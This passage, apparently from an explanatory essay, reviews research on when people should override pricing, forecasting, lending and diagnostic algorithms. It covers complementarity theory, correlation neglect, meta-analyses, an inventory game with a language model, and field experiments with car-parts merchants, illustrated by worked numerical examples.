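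The second experiment tested warnings, which appeared when the inputs were unusual, and endorsements, which appeared when they were typical. Warnings reduced the average distance from the optimal prediction by 35 per cent, endorsements by 28 per cent, and both together by 49 per cent. The third experiment found that the messages still worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data ("fringeliers" in the study). This is useful because a firm has to set a cutoff somewhere between usual and unusual inputs.

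A 49 per cent cut is large but may not undo all the damage. If the same cut applied to the participants in the first experiment, they would still be 24 to 41 per cent further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind of case.

These messages also depend entirely on the inputs the software receives. On the day of a football match, the station's inputs may all look typical, so the manager would see an endorsement even though the forecast is 38 units too low. Staff should take an endorsement to mean that the inputs are ordinary, not that the forecast is right. A firm could reduce the risk by listing the inputs beside each endorsement.

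Firms can also tell employees where the software has performed badly before. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people details of an AI's performance on particular groups of cases. In tests with 225 participants, who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds, these descriptions could improve accuracy. They helped people identify the AI's failures and made them rely on it more when it was more accurate than they were. But a firm can only describe failures it has already found, so this is little help with new kinds of cases.

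Without such help, surprise may make people less critical. Domenico Di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo ran three experiments on how people respond to AI suggestions, summarised by Di Prisco in IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*. When events went as expected, people tended to dismiss suggestions that contradicted their view. When something unexpected happened, they assumed the AI must be right and tried to make sense of its suggestion. If they couldn't, they became more likely to accept it blindly, even when it was absurd. Selective overriding requires the opposite, because software is most likely to be wrong in unusual circumstances.

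### Disagreeing with a loan recommendation

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a more encouraging field experiment, in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. Together they outperformed either one alone, and did so in all four conditions, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

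This gain required disagreement, because an evaluator who always agrees reproduces the algorithm's decisions. But Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The more accurate an algorithm is, the more selective an evaluator must be about overriding it. Suppose an algorithm makes the right recommendation on 900 of 1,000 applications and all mistakes are equally serious. Overrides then help overall only if more than half of them are right, but an evaluator who overrides at random will be right one time in ten. For overrides to correct as many mistakes as they introduce, the evaluator must be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the algorithm improves to 990 right recommendations,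 the evaluator must be 99 times as likely.

People may pay less attention to an algorithm's decisions as the algorithm improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models workers who put in less effort as AI gets better, because their effort makes less difference. In that model, a better algorithm can make the combined results of the person and the algorithm worse.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators chose their disagreements well when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting a steady income and no missed payments. Seeing the rationale made such contradictions easier to notice. According to ASU News, it did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and effective.

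General differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not add value. A firm can't assume it will benefit from hiring people who think differently from its software, because those people also need some sign that the software is wrong in the particular case.

The main benefit in the experiment was rejecting fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who then defaulted. That is impressive if defaults are expensive. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €500 and a default costs €5,000. Approving an applicant the algorithm would reject is then worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above about 91 per cent. But with such unequal costs, even a rise in defaults too small to be statistically significant could cancel the benefit, so a lender would want to see the effect on profit as well as on the number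 of errors.

Evaluators can also act on information that the algorithm lacks. LendingClub, an American lender, picks some borrowers at random for verification, which gives staff a chance to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and finds that this review led to significantly higher interest rates. The changes in rates also predicted who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted, which is evidence that staff were selective rather than suspicious of borrowers in general. The study attributes this result to staff detecting hidden risk, although higher rates can also cause defaults.

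### Monitors with no extra information

People do worse when they have nothing to base their selection on. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether to receive a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers picked almost identical recommendations and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

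The right to make changes increased the share of choices in favour of the algorithm from 66 to 73 per cent. It also made the predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles in the group that could make changes and 17.4 in the group that couldn't. Participants who were allowed to make changes altered 63 per cent of the recommendations.

The human monitors in Sele and Chugunova's study were slightly less likely to change the worst recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, than the others. They changed 60 per cent of the worst and 64 per cent of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake".

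That conclusion is fair for this experiment, but participants had little chance of doing better. They saw the same profile as the algorithm, knew less about American schools, and received no feedback during the task. A recommendation may have been 26 percentiles off because of something that wasn't in the profile, such as illness on the day of the test. The results are weak evidence about monitors who have private information. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could open a family's file, do seem to have noticed many of the wrong scores.

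A firm might still let staff make adjustments that leave the algorithm slightly less accurate if this gets them to use it. In the experiment this did not reduce the overall error, because the human recommendations were just as good. It could help if people who reject the algorithm use a worse method. If the right to make changes still raised uptake from 66 to 73 per cent and the algorithm's average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, the overall error would fall only if the other method's average error were above about 23.7 percentiles.

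### Fixed limits or free discretion

If people are bad at choosing when to intervene, a firm can instead use a fixed guardrail that overrides the software based only on the number it produces. This works when extreme numbers are usually wrong, but it doesn't catch wrong numbers that look ordinary.

Suppose the station's data feed fails on 1 per cent of days, and the software then forecasts 300 when demand is 100. Another 5 per cent of days have events. The manager's forecasts still have a random error with a standard deviation of 10.

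| Rule | Squared error on ordinary days | On event days | On faulty days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 | 1,444 | 40,000 | 476 |
| Fixed range of 80 to 150 | 4 | 1,444 | 2,500 | 101 |
| Half weight on the manager's forecast every day | 26 | 386 | 10,025 | 144 |
| Fixed range, and the manager's forecast on event days | 4 | 100 | 2,500 | 34 |
| Manager's forecast on event days and faulty days only | 4 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

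The fixed range prevents the worst errors and stops the manager from meddling on ordinary days. But because 102 is inside the range, the manager can't use what they know about events. Free discretion lets them use that knowledge, but a manager who weights every forecast equally loses much of the software's accuracy on ordinary days and still orders far too much when the feed fails. The last row has the lowest error, but only a manager who always knew when to override could achieve it.

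A fixed range can also discard useful information from the software. If a motorway closure sends traffic past the station and the software has traffic data, it may correctly forecast 200, which the range would cut to 150. A manager with discretion could look at the road and accept the forecast. But Di Prisco and Dello Russo's experiments suggest that people in an unfamiliar situation might accept a mistaken 200 just as readily.

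The fourth row combines the two remedies and requires much less work from the manager than the last row. The range deals with absurd numbers automatically, and the manager intervenes only when they know a specific fact that the software lacks. This is close to the instruction that worked in Balakrishnan and colleagues' third experiment. Lu similarly recommends that banks set rules for when staff may override an algorithm. Such a rule should not require too much proof, or the manager will keep quiet about a rumour that is probably true.

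The right amount of discretion also depends on what the employee wants. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to record as numbers. They added less where their own interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. An officer who earns a bonus for each loan may know which rejected applicants are too risky and approve them anyway. A fixed limit on loan size would prevent some of these losses, but it would also block a large loan to a sound business that only the officer has visited.

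## Complementarity: when the pair beats both the person and the algorithm

A lender may know that its loan officers' overrides improve on the algorithm, but not whether the officers would do better still without it. Complementarity covers both comparisons. If L_H is the person's average loss when working alone, L_A the algorithm's, and L_HA their loss when they work together, complementarity means

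L_HA < min(L_H, L_A).

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use this definition but point out that meeting it guarantees little. A firm can check whether a pair meets it only once the right answers are known. Two poor forecasters can meet it if their joint forecasts are slightly better than either's own. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the gain or what is needed to achieve it.

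Complementarity is hard to achieve. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A person reviews them all and corrects 30 of the errors. The pair beats the algorithm only if the person wrongly changes fewer than 30 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 3.3 per cent. Someone who wrongly changes 5 per cent of them adds 45 errors, which raises the total to 115.

If the person spoils only 20 correct decisions, the pair makes 90 errors. That is complementarity only if the person alone would have made more than 90. At two minutes a case, the review takes more than 33 hours, or over three hours for each of the 10 errors it removes on balance.

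A guardrail only has to improve on the algorithm's decisions. Campagner and colleagues split synergy into two requirements, that the pair does better than the algorithm and that it does better than the person, and a firm committed to its software can ignore the second. Chen and colleagues' condition for a useful cap implies that the person who sets a guardrail need not be a good decision-maker alone. Someone who would get 400 of the 1,000 decisions wrong alone can still improve the algorithm's results by recognising 30 blatant mistakes and leaving the rest alone. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, as it often will be when data are abundant, any pair that beats the algorithm also beats the person.

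### Being good at different cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds. On cases of kind i, the algorithm's loss is a_i and the unaided person's is h_i. The model assumes that the pair's loss depends only on these two numbers and always lies between them, so it is a weighted average:

c_i = (1 − w_i)a_i + w_i h_i.

Here w_i is the weight on the person, from 0 to 1. Complementarity is impossible if either the person or the algorithm is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, because switching between them then gains nothing. It is also impossible if the weight never changes, because the pair's overall loss is then a weighted average of L_A and L_H, which can't be lower than both.

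In the paper's medical example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common groups, and the doctors weight their own view at 0.25 for the first group and 0.75 for the second.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar strengths:** first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
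| Second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **More varied strengths:** first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors are equally selective in both versions, but they beat the algorithm only in the lower half of the table, where it matters more whom they follow. If the algorithm is better on average, the general condition for complementarity is

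(L_H − L_A) · E[w] < Cov(w, a − h).

The left-hand side is the loss from giving weight to someone who is worse on average, and the right-hand side is the gain from giving that weight in the right cases. In both versions of the example, the loss is 0.125. The gain is 0.10 in the first version, so the pair does 0.025 worse than the algorithm. In the second, the gain is 0.175, so the pair does 0.05 better.

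Complementarity is possible even when the same cases are hard for both the person and the algorithm. For example, both can do worse on blurred images than on sharp ones, provided that the gap between the person's accuracy and the algorithm's changes enough between the two kinds of image.

Complementarity can still make some people worse off. In the second version, the average error for patients of the second kind rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the algorithm's help. Donahue and colleagues prove that under complementarity, the error for at least one kind of case is always at least as high as with the person alone. If every kind improved, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every kind, which would make complementarity impossible. A lender or hospital should therefore check which people the extra errors affect.

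The assumption that the pair's loss lies between the two separate losses is reasonable for yes-or-no decisions, but it often fails for numbers. If one forecaster says 90 and another says 110 when demand is 100, their average is right although both were 10 units off. A simple average could beat both the software and the manager at the fuel station in the same way. The assumption can also fail with clipping. Suppose the best price is $4.95, the software proposes $5.10, and the manager alone would charge $4.80, so each is 15 cents off. The station's cap lowers the software's price to $5.00, which is only 5 cents off.

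### What a disagreement means

Giving the right weight to the person and the algorithm requires knowing which is more likely to be right when they disagree. Their stated confidence isn't enough to determine this, even when it is accurate.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn a person's and an algorithm's probabilities into a yes or a no. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning, for example, that nine in ten applicants given a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan do repay it. They prove that a rule can be guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate party, whatever the data, only if it follows the same party in essentially every case.

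Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in each of two towns. In both towns, a loan officer and an algorithm each estimate that 500 applicants have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the other 500 have a 40 per cent chance.

| Officer | Algorithm | Applications | Would repay, first town | Would repay, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 450 | 450 | 400 |
| 90% | 40% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
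| 40% | 90% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 40% | 450 | 200 | 150 |

The officer and the algorithm are perfectly calibrated in both towns, and each would make 250 errors alone. If the lender averages their probabilities, or follows whichever is more confident, it approves all 100 disputed applications. This produces 300 errors in the first town, more than either would make alone, and 200 in the second. Rejecting all the disputed applications would instead produce 200 errors in the first town and 300 in the second. The lender can't tell from the probabilities which town it is in. To find out, it needs a record of how disputed loans turned out, which it will have only if it approved some of them.

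Peng and colleagues identify two ways round the problem. A firm can learn from such a record, or it can combine judgements that are known to be independent, though it can rarely guarantee this for a person and an algorithm. Their theorem also has an exception when a calibrated person gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Following that person is then always safe, but 95 per cent is not enough. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overruled only obvious mistakes. But people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, in which case they are not calibrated and the exception doesn't apply.

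The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a rule can still work well in particular cases, as averaging does in the second town. The theorem also covers only rules that use the probabilities alone. An officer who reads the disputed applications may notice what distinguishes the good ones. The result doesn't extend to forecasts judged by squared error, where a simple average never does worse than the worse of the two forecasts.

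Campagner and colleagues start from how disagreements turn out. Suppose that whenever the person and the algorithm agree, the final decision is the one they agree on. The pair then beats both if and only if two conditions hold:

- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the algorithm, the algorithm is wrong more often than it is right.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the algorithm against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

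If the algorithm is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats both when the person corrects more of the algorithm's errors than they introduce. For example, a person who corrects 30 errors must spoil fewer than 30 correct decisions. This follows from counting errors and needs no theory of how people think, but it assumes that people keep any answer that they and the algorithm both gave. If people sometimes reject such an answer, the firm must also count the errors that this removes and creates.

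The paper applies these conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of correct diagnoses. The last two, calculated from the paper's counts, show what doctors did when only their first diagnosis or only the AI's answer was correct.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Dropped a right answer when the AI was wrong |
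|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 66% | 22% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 19% | 10% |

In the last three studies, the person and the algorithm together beat either one alone. In the first four, where the AI was clearly better than the doctors, human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it.

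Their counts don't fit that explanation well. Across the four failures, doctors gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 169 of 1,188 cases (14 per cent), but kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66 per cent). They usually kept their own answer, whether or not it was right, and having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them more attached to it.

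A better algorithm also makes human correction harder for a simpler reason. Doctors, like the loan evaluators, then have to be more selective about overriding it, so they can fail the test even if they defer to it no more than before.

The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain even though doctors violated the agreement assumption. They changed 16 correct answers that the AI had supported and corrected 10 wrong answers that the AI had shared. The net loss of 6 correct diagnoses was far smaller than the gain from resolving disagreements well. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The other two, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real systems and both found synergy, but two studies are too few to show that using a real system was the reason.

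### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement can mislead as well. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the sick and 1 per cent of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5 per cent. Two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83 per cent, which may justify a treatment that one flag could not. But if both flags are reactions to the same shadow on a scan, the second adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.5 per cent. A doctor who mistook them for separate evidence would treat patients of whom more than nine in ten were healthy.

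This example comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which studies what happens when people ignore such overlap, as the radiologists did in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The paper shows that, for squared error and similar losses, the AI's benefit to a person equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. If the penalty exceeds the value, the person would do better without the AI.

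To calculate the penalty, the paper considers a person estimating a number. The precision of a piece of evidence is 1 divided by its variance, so better evidence has higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person treats the two sets of evidence as separate, the expected squared error is

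1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error we would get if the evidence were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's evidence.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
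| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A person who ignores the overlap is slightly worse off with the weak AI, achieves complementarity with the medium one and should leave the decision to the strong one. Allowing for the overlap gives a better estimate than either the person or the AI alone in every row. For someone who ignores it, even a weak AI helps if less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, but complementarity is impossible in this example if more than three-quarters is shared, however good the AI is.

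More records of the same kind can raise the AI's precision, but Amin and colleagues show that the share of its evidence that people already know stays roughly constant. They conclude that the AI alone must eventually do best unless people learn to use it better. That conclusion holds only if the AI's precision can keep rising, and in their model the available evidence limits it. If only a tenth of the AI's evidence is shared with the person, the AI needs about 5.7 times the precision of the person's evidence before it does better alone, and it may never have access to that much evidence.

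The model also assumes that people know how reliable each source is and misjudge only how much the sources overlap. The doctors who kept two-thirds of their wrong answers made a different mistake by giving the AI too little weight, so the thresholds above don't apply to them.

### What experiments have found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. Differences are in standard deviations, so a score of 0.5 means the combination did better by half the typical spread in performance.

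| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating content such as text or images | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
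| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, did better alone than the pair did. Comparing the pair with the stronger one is slightly unfair when the two are about equally good, because the benchmark is whichever happened to score higher in the experiment. However, the loss in the bottom row is too large to dismiss for that reason.

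People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. The meta-analysis suggests that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. In Cabrera and colleagues' bird-classification task, for example, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When people in the same study had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time.

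The bottom row is a warning for a data-rich firm whose software outperforms its staff, but it doesn't predict that firm's results, especially since the meta-analysis didn't test private information as a factor. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Better AI has not removed the shortfall. It also appears in the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which draws on almost entirely different experiments with generative AI. In that synthesis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The newer evidence is stronger, but it still compares different experiments, which may also differ in other ways. AI agents searched for papers and extracted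 the data for the synthesis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about ordinary pricing and forecasting software.

Many participants may never have had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants the right answers. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to show more synergy, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants also received feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Demand planners get this kind of feedback when sales figures come in, but managers who set prices never learn what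 the best price was.

### An inventory game with language models

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found complementarity in ordering stock, a task much closer to the fuel station's. A standard formula estimated demand from past figures and recommended an order, which a large language model could then change. The tests covered 1,320 ordering problems, 720 with artificial demand patterns and 600 based on sales at the fashion chain H&M. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without holding leftover stock. With Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the formula alone averaged 0.445, the model alone 0.494 and the two together 0.538.

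The language model's changes helped most where the formula's assumptions were wrong. The changes raised the average score from 0.154 to 0.385 when delivery times varied and some orders never arrived, but lowered it from 0.802 to 0.771 when demand was stable and deliveries were predictable. The model sometimes responded to random variation as if it were a trend, as a manager might.

In a classroom experiment, 69 participants then played three of the H&M-based problems. Each used a different arrangement for each problem, although some didn't finish all three.

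| Arrangement | Average score on the three problems |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person decides after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 |
| Language model decides, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person decides after seeing both recommendations and the language model's reasons | 0.534 |

The last arrangement beat both the person without the language model and the automated software, outperforming the better of the two by about 10 per cent. The person without the language model had still seen the formula's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with no software at all. The evidence about people comes from three problems rather than 1,320.

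In one of the three, a quarter of all orders never arrived. The formula still counted them as stock on its way, and the language model often failed to detect the problem, so participants ordered more to compensate. In another, they ordered fewer blazers in summer than the model recommended, and more as autumn approached.

Participants who could only give guidance noticed the same things. One wrote that the figure for stock in transit was inaccurate and that the language model should ignore it. But participants could intervene only every fourth period, and the model had to turn their advice into an order. This arrangement scored no better than the software alone. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or more frequent guidance might close the gap.

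Players using the AI can do better on average than both the AI and unaided players, even if no individual does better than both the AI and their own unaided play. This could happen if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it.

To test for this, the study would ideally compare each person's score with the language model, b, with a, the higher of that person's score without it and the automated software's score. No one played the same problem both ways, so the researchers compared groups. Let F_a(t) be the share of people for whom a is at most t, and F_b(t) the share for whom b is at most t. Then

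P(b > a) ≥ max over t of [F_a(t) − F_b(t)].

Suppose 80 per cent of people would score at most 0.5 with the better of their two options, but only 20 per cent score at most 0.5 when working with the language model. Even if those 20 per cent all belong to the original 80, the other 60 per cent must score higher working with the model than with either option. The estimated minimum share of participants who did better with the model than with their better option was 60 per cent in the first problem, 30 per cent in the second and 36 per cent in the third.

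These figures count any gain, however small, and do not measure how much other people lost. Only the first problem had an average gain clearly above zero, at 0.048, and in the second the average effect on individuals was slightly negative, at −0.012. The method also measures the gap between the groups at the score where it is widest, which exaggerates the gap in small samples, and each group had only about 20 people. With continuous scores, two groups of that size would typically show a widest gap of 15 to 20 percentage points even if the arrangement made no difference. The 60 per cent figure is therefore much more convincing than the other two.

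Each problem began with only five past demand values, so the experiment doesn't directly test what people add when data are abundant. With several years of sales data, suitable software would learn that blazers sell badly in summer, and the participants would lose that advantage. But the formula had no way to detect a lost order, so it would keep mishandling missing deliveries however long its record of demand became.

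## Field evidence from retail, inventory and pricing

Merchants who stock real shops know more than people playing an inventory game because they talk to suppliers and handle the same products for years. They also bear the consequences of their decisions. Their software usually has years of sales records too. Two field experiments in the American car-parts trade tested whether merchants should be able to overrule such software, with opposite results.

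### Vetoing the removal of a part

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment with a retailer whose merchants decide which spare parts its shops stock. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which don't fit other models, and customers who can't drive their car won't wait for a back order. The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop, using local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. The tool flagged poor sellers for removal. Merchants could veto a removal, and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

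For 12 months, the retailer ignored the vetoes in a random 15 per cent of the shops for each part and followed them in the rest. This let the researchers compare the same part in shops that kept it and shops that removed it. Overall, the vetoes lowered profit by 5.77 per cent. They raised profit by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, but the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline.

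Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants learned about new parts from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can therefore see which parts are selling before an independent retailer has sold any. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time. Their explanation is plausible, but the tool also had almost no sales history for a new part, so an experienced merchant might have beaten it without inside information. The overall result can't rule out this simpler explanation.

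### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In the later experiment, by Kesavan and colleagues (2025), the merchants could intervene at an earlier stage, by changing the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to decide how to stock the shops. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products from 96 suppliers. Merchants could change the software's forecasts for one group of products, while the forecasts for the other group went straight into the algorithm. The two groups were similar in margin, stock levels and supplier size.

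This time human intervention raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average, even though the merchants intervened often, changing about four in five forecasts for established products. The merchants in the earlier experiment also overrode the software most of the time, but lost money by doing so. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding its inventory software more than 80 per cent of the time after a year. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the experts or the software were at fault.

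### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is what the merchants could change. Suppose a part costs the retailer $40 and sells for $80, and keeping one on the shelf costs $10 a year. Stocking it pays only if the shop sells at least one every four years, or 0.25 a year. The software forecasts 0.1 sales a year, while a merchant thinks 0.2 is more realistic.

If the merchant can change only the forecast, the software will still remove the part, because 0.2 is below 0.25. A merchant with a veto may feel that the software has underrated the part and keep it. The shop then loses $2 a year even if the merchant's forecast is right. With a veto, merchants have to judge demand and also weigh it against the cost of holding stock, and software is better at the weighing. Flicker's experiments on ordering, in which people forecast and software chose the order, support the same conclusion.

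Also, the vetoes could correct only forecasts that were too low. A merchant could use a veto to keep a part that the tool had flagged for removal, but not to remove one that it had missed. In the later experiment, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and their changes averaged close to zero.

The mix of products doesn't explain the contrast. New parts, where merchants did best in both experiments, made up only 3 per cent of products in the later one. But the quality of the software may have differed, and neither experiment compared merchants who had a veto with merchants who controlled the forecast. The evidence therefore only suggests that the stage of intervention matters.

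Brau and colleagues provide some support for the idea, as their learning algorithm beat direct adjustment by planners. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes a version of it in which planners only indicate that a special event such as a promotion is coming, and the software estimates how much the event will add to sales. Planners still contribute their knowledge of upcoming events but no longer estimate the effect on sales, where they tend to overreact.

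### Which products the gain came from

In the later experiment, most of the extra profit came from a small share of the products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin (units sold multiplied by the margin per unit).

| Products, ranked by gross margin | Share of total gross margin | Share of the net gain from merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
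| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Next three tenths | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Bottom four tenths | 2.7% | −9.1% |

The top two tenths of products earned 83 per cent of the gross margin and account for 97 per cent of the net gain, so the gain is only somewhat more concentrated than the margin. It is more revealing that merchants lowered profit in three of the four lowest tenths, on products that hardly mattered to the firm.

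If the retailer had let merchants change forecasts only for the top three tenths of products, the gain would have been about 7 per cent larger, and merchants could have skipped the other 70 per cent. This estimate is slightly too high because it picks the best groups after seeing the results. The merchants did little to concentrate their effort. Among established products, they changed 82 per cent of the forecasts in the high-margin half and 79 per cent in the low-margin half, although their changes in the high-margin half were somewhat larger.

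Merchants also improved forecasts more for products with a shorter sales history. They more than halved the average squared forecast error for growth products (from 5.98 to 2.35) but left it almost unchanged for established ones (2.26 to 2.25), where better forecasts for high-margin products seem to have offset worse ones for the rest. Among established products, the merchants' changes raised profit by 0.12 standard deviations in the high-margin half and made no clear difference in the low-margin half.

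So the merchants were still useful despite a long history, but a long history can contain little data. Annual stock turnover in the car-parts trade is close to one. If a shop sells one of a given part in a typical year, ten years of records contain about ten sales, and an estimate of the yearly rate will typically be off by about 30 per cent. Software can pool the records of hundreds of shops, but pooling obscures what is unusual about each shop.

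The later experiment also partly tests whether merchants learn from their suppliers. The merchants' changes raised profit more on parts from large suppliers, who presumably see more of the market. However, forecasts did not improve detectably more for those parts than for parts from small suppliers. The merchants may have had better information about a few valuable parts, or the extra profit may have come from something other than accuracy.

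### Why a better forecast may not earn more

Average squared error, a standard measure of forecast error, weights every product equally, even though errors on some products cost the retailer more. Suppose the forecasts for two parts are each off by 10 units, and each unit of error costs the retailer $40 for the first part and $1 for the second. If a merchant's adjustments reduce the first error to 8 but increase the second to 13, the average squared error rises from 100 to 116.5, but the retailer saves $80 on the first part and loses $3 on the second.

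An error is also harmless if it doesn't change the decision. In the earlier example, a shop should stock the part if it expects to sell at least 0.25 a year. Lowering the forecast from 3 to 2 doesn't change whether the shop stocks the part, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 makes the shop stop stocking it, even though the first change can add far more to the squared error.

The direction of a forecast error also matters. The bakery loses €4 for every loaf it runs short and €1 for every loaf left over. If it bakes exactly what it forecasts, a forecast 8 loaves too low costs it €32, while a forecast 10 loaves too high costs it €10, even though the second forecast is less accurate.

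Forecasters know this, and it tempts them to add a safety margin to their forecasts. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite a survey in which 64 per cent of forecasters thought forecasting too low was the more costly mistake. They also cite experiments on service levels, the target for how reliably a firm should meet demand from stock. People who knew the target was high raised their forecasts, even when told to predict the most likely demand.

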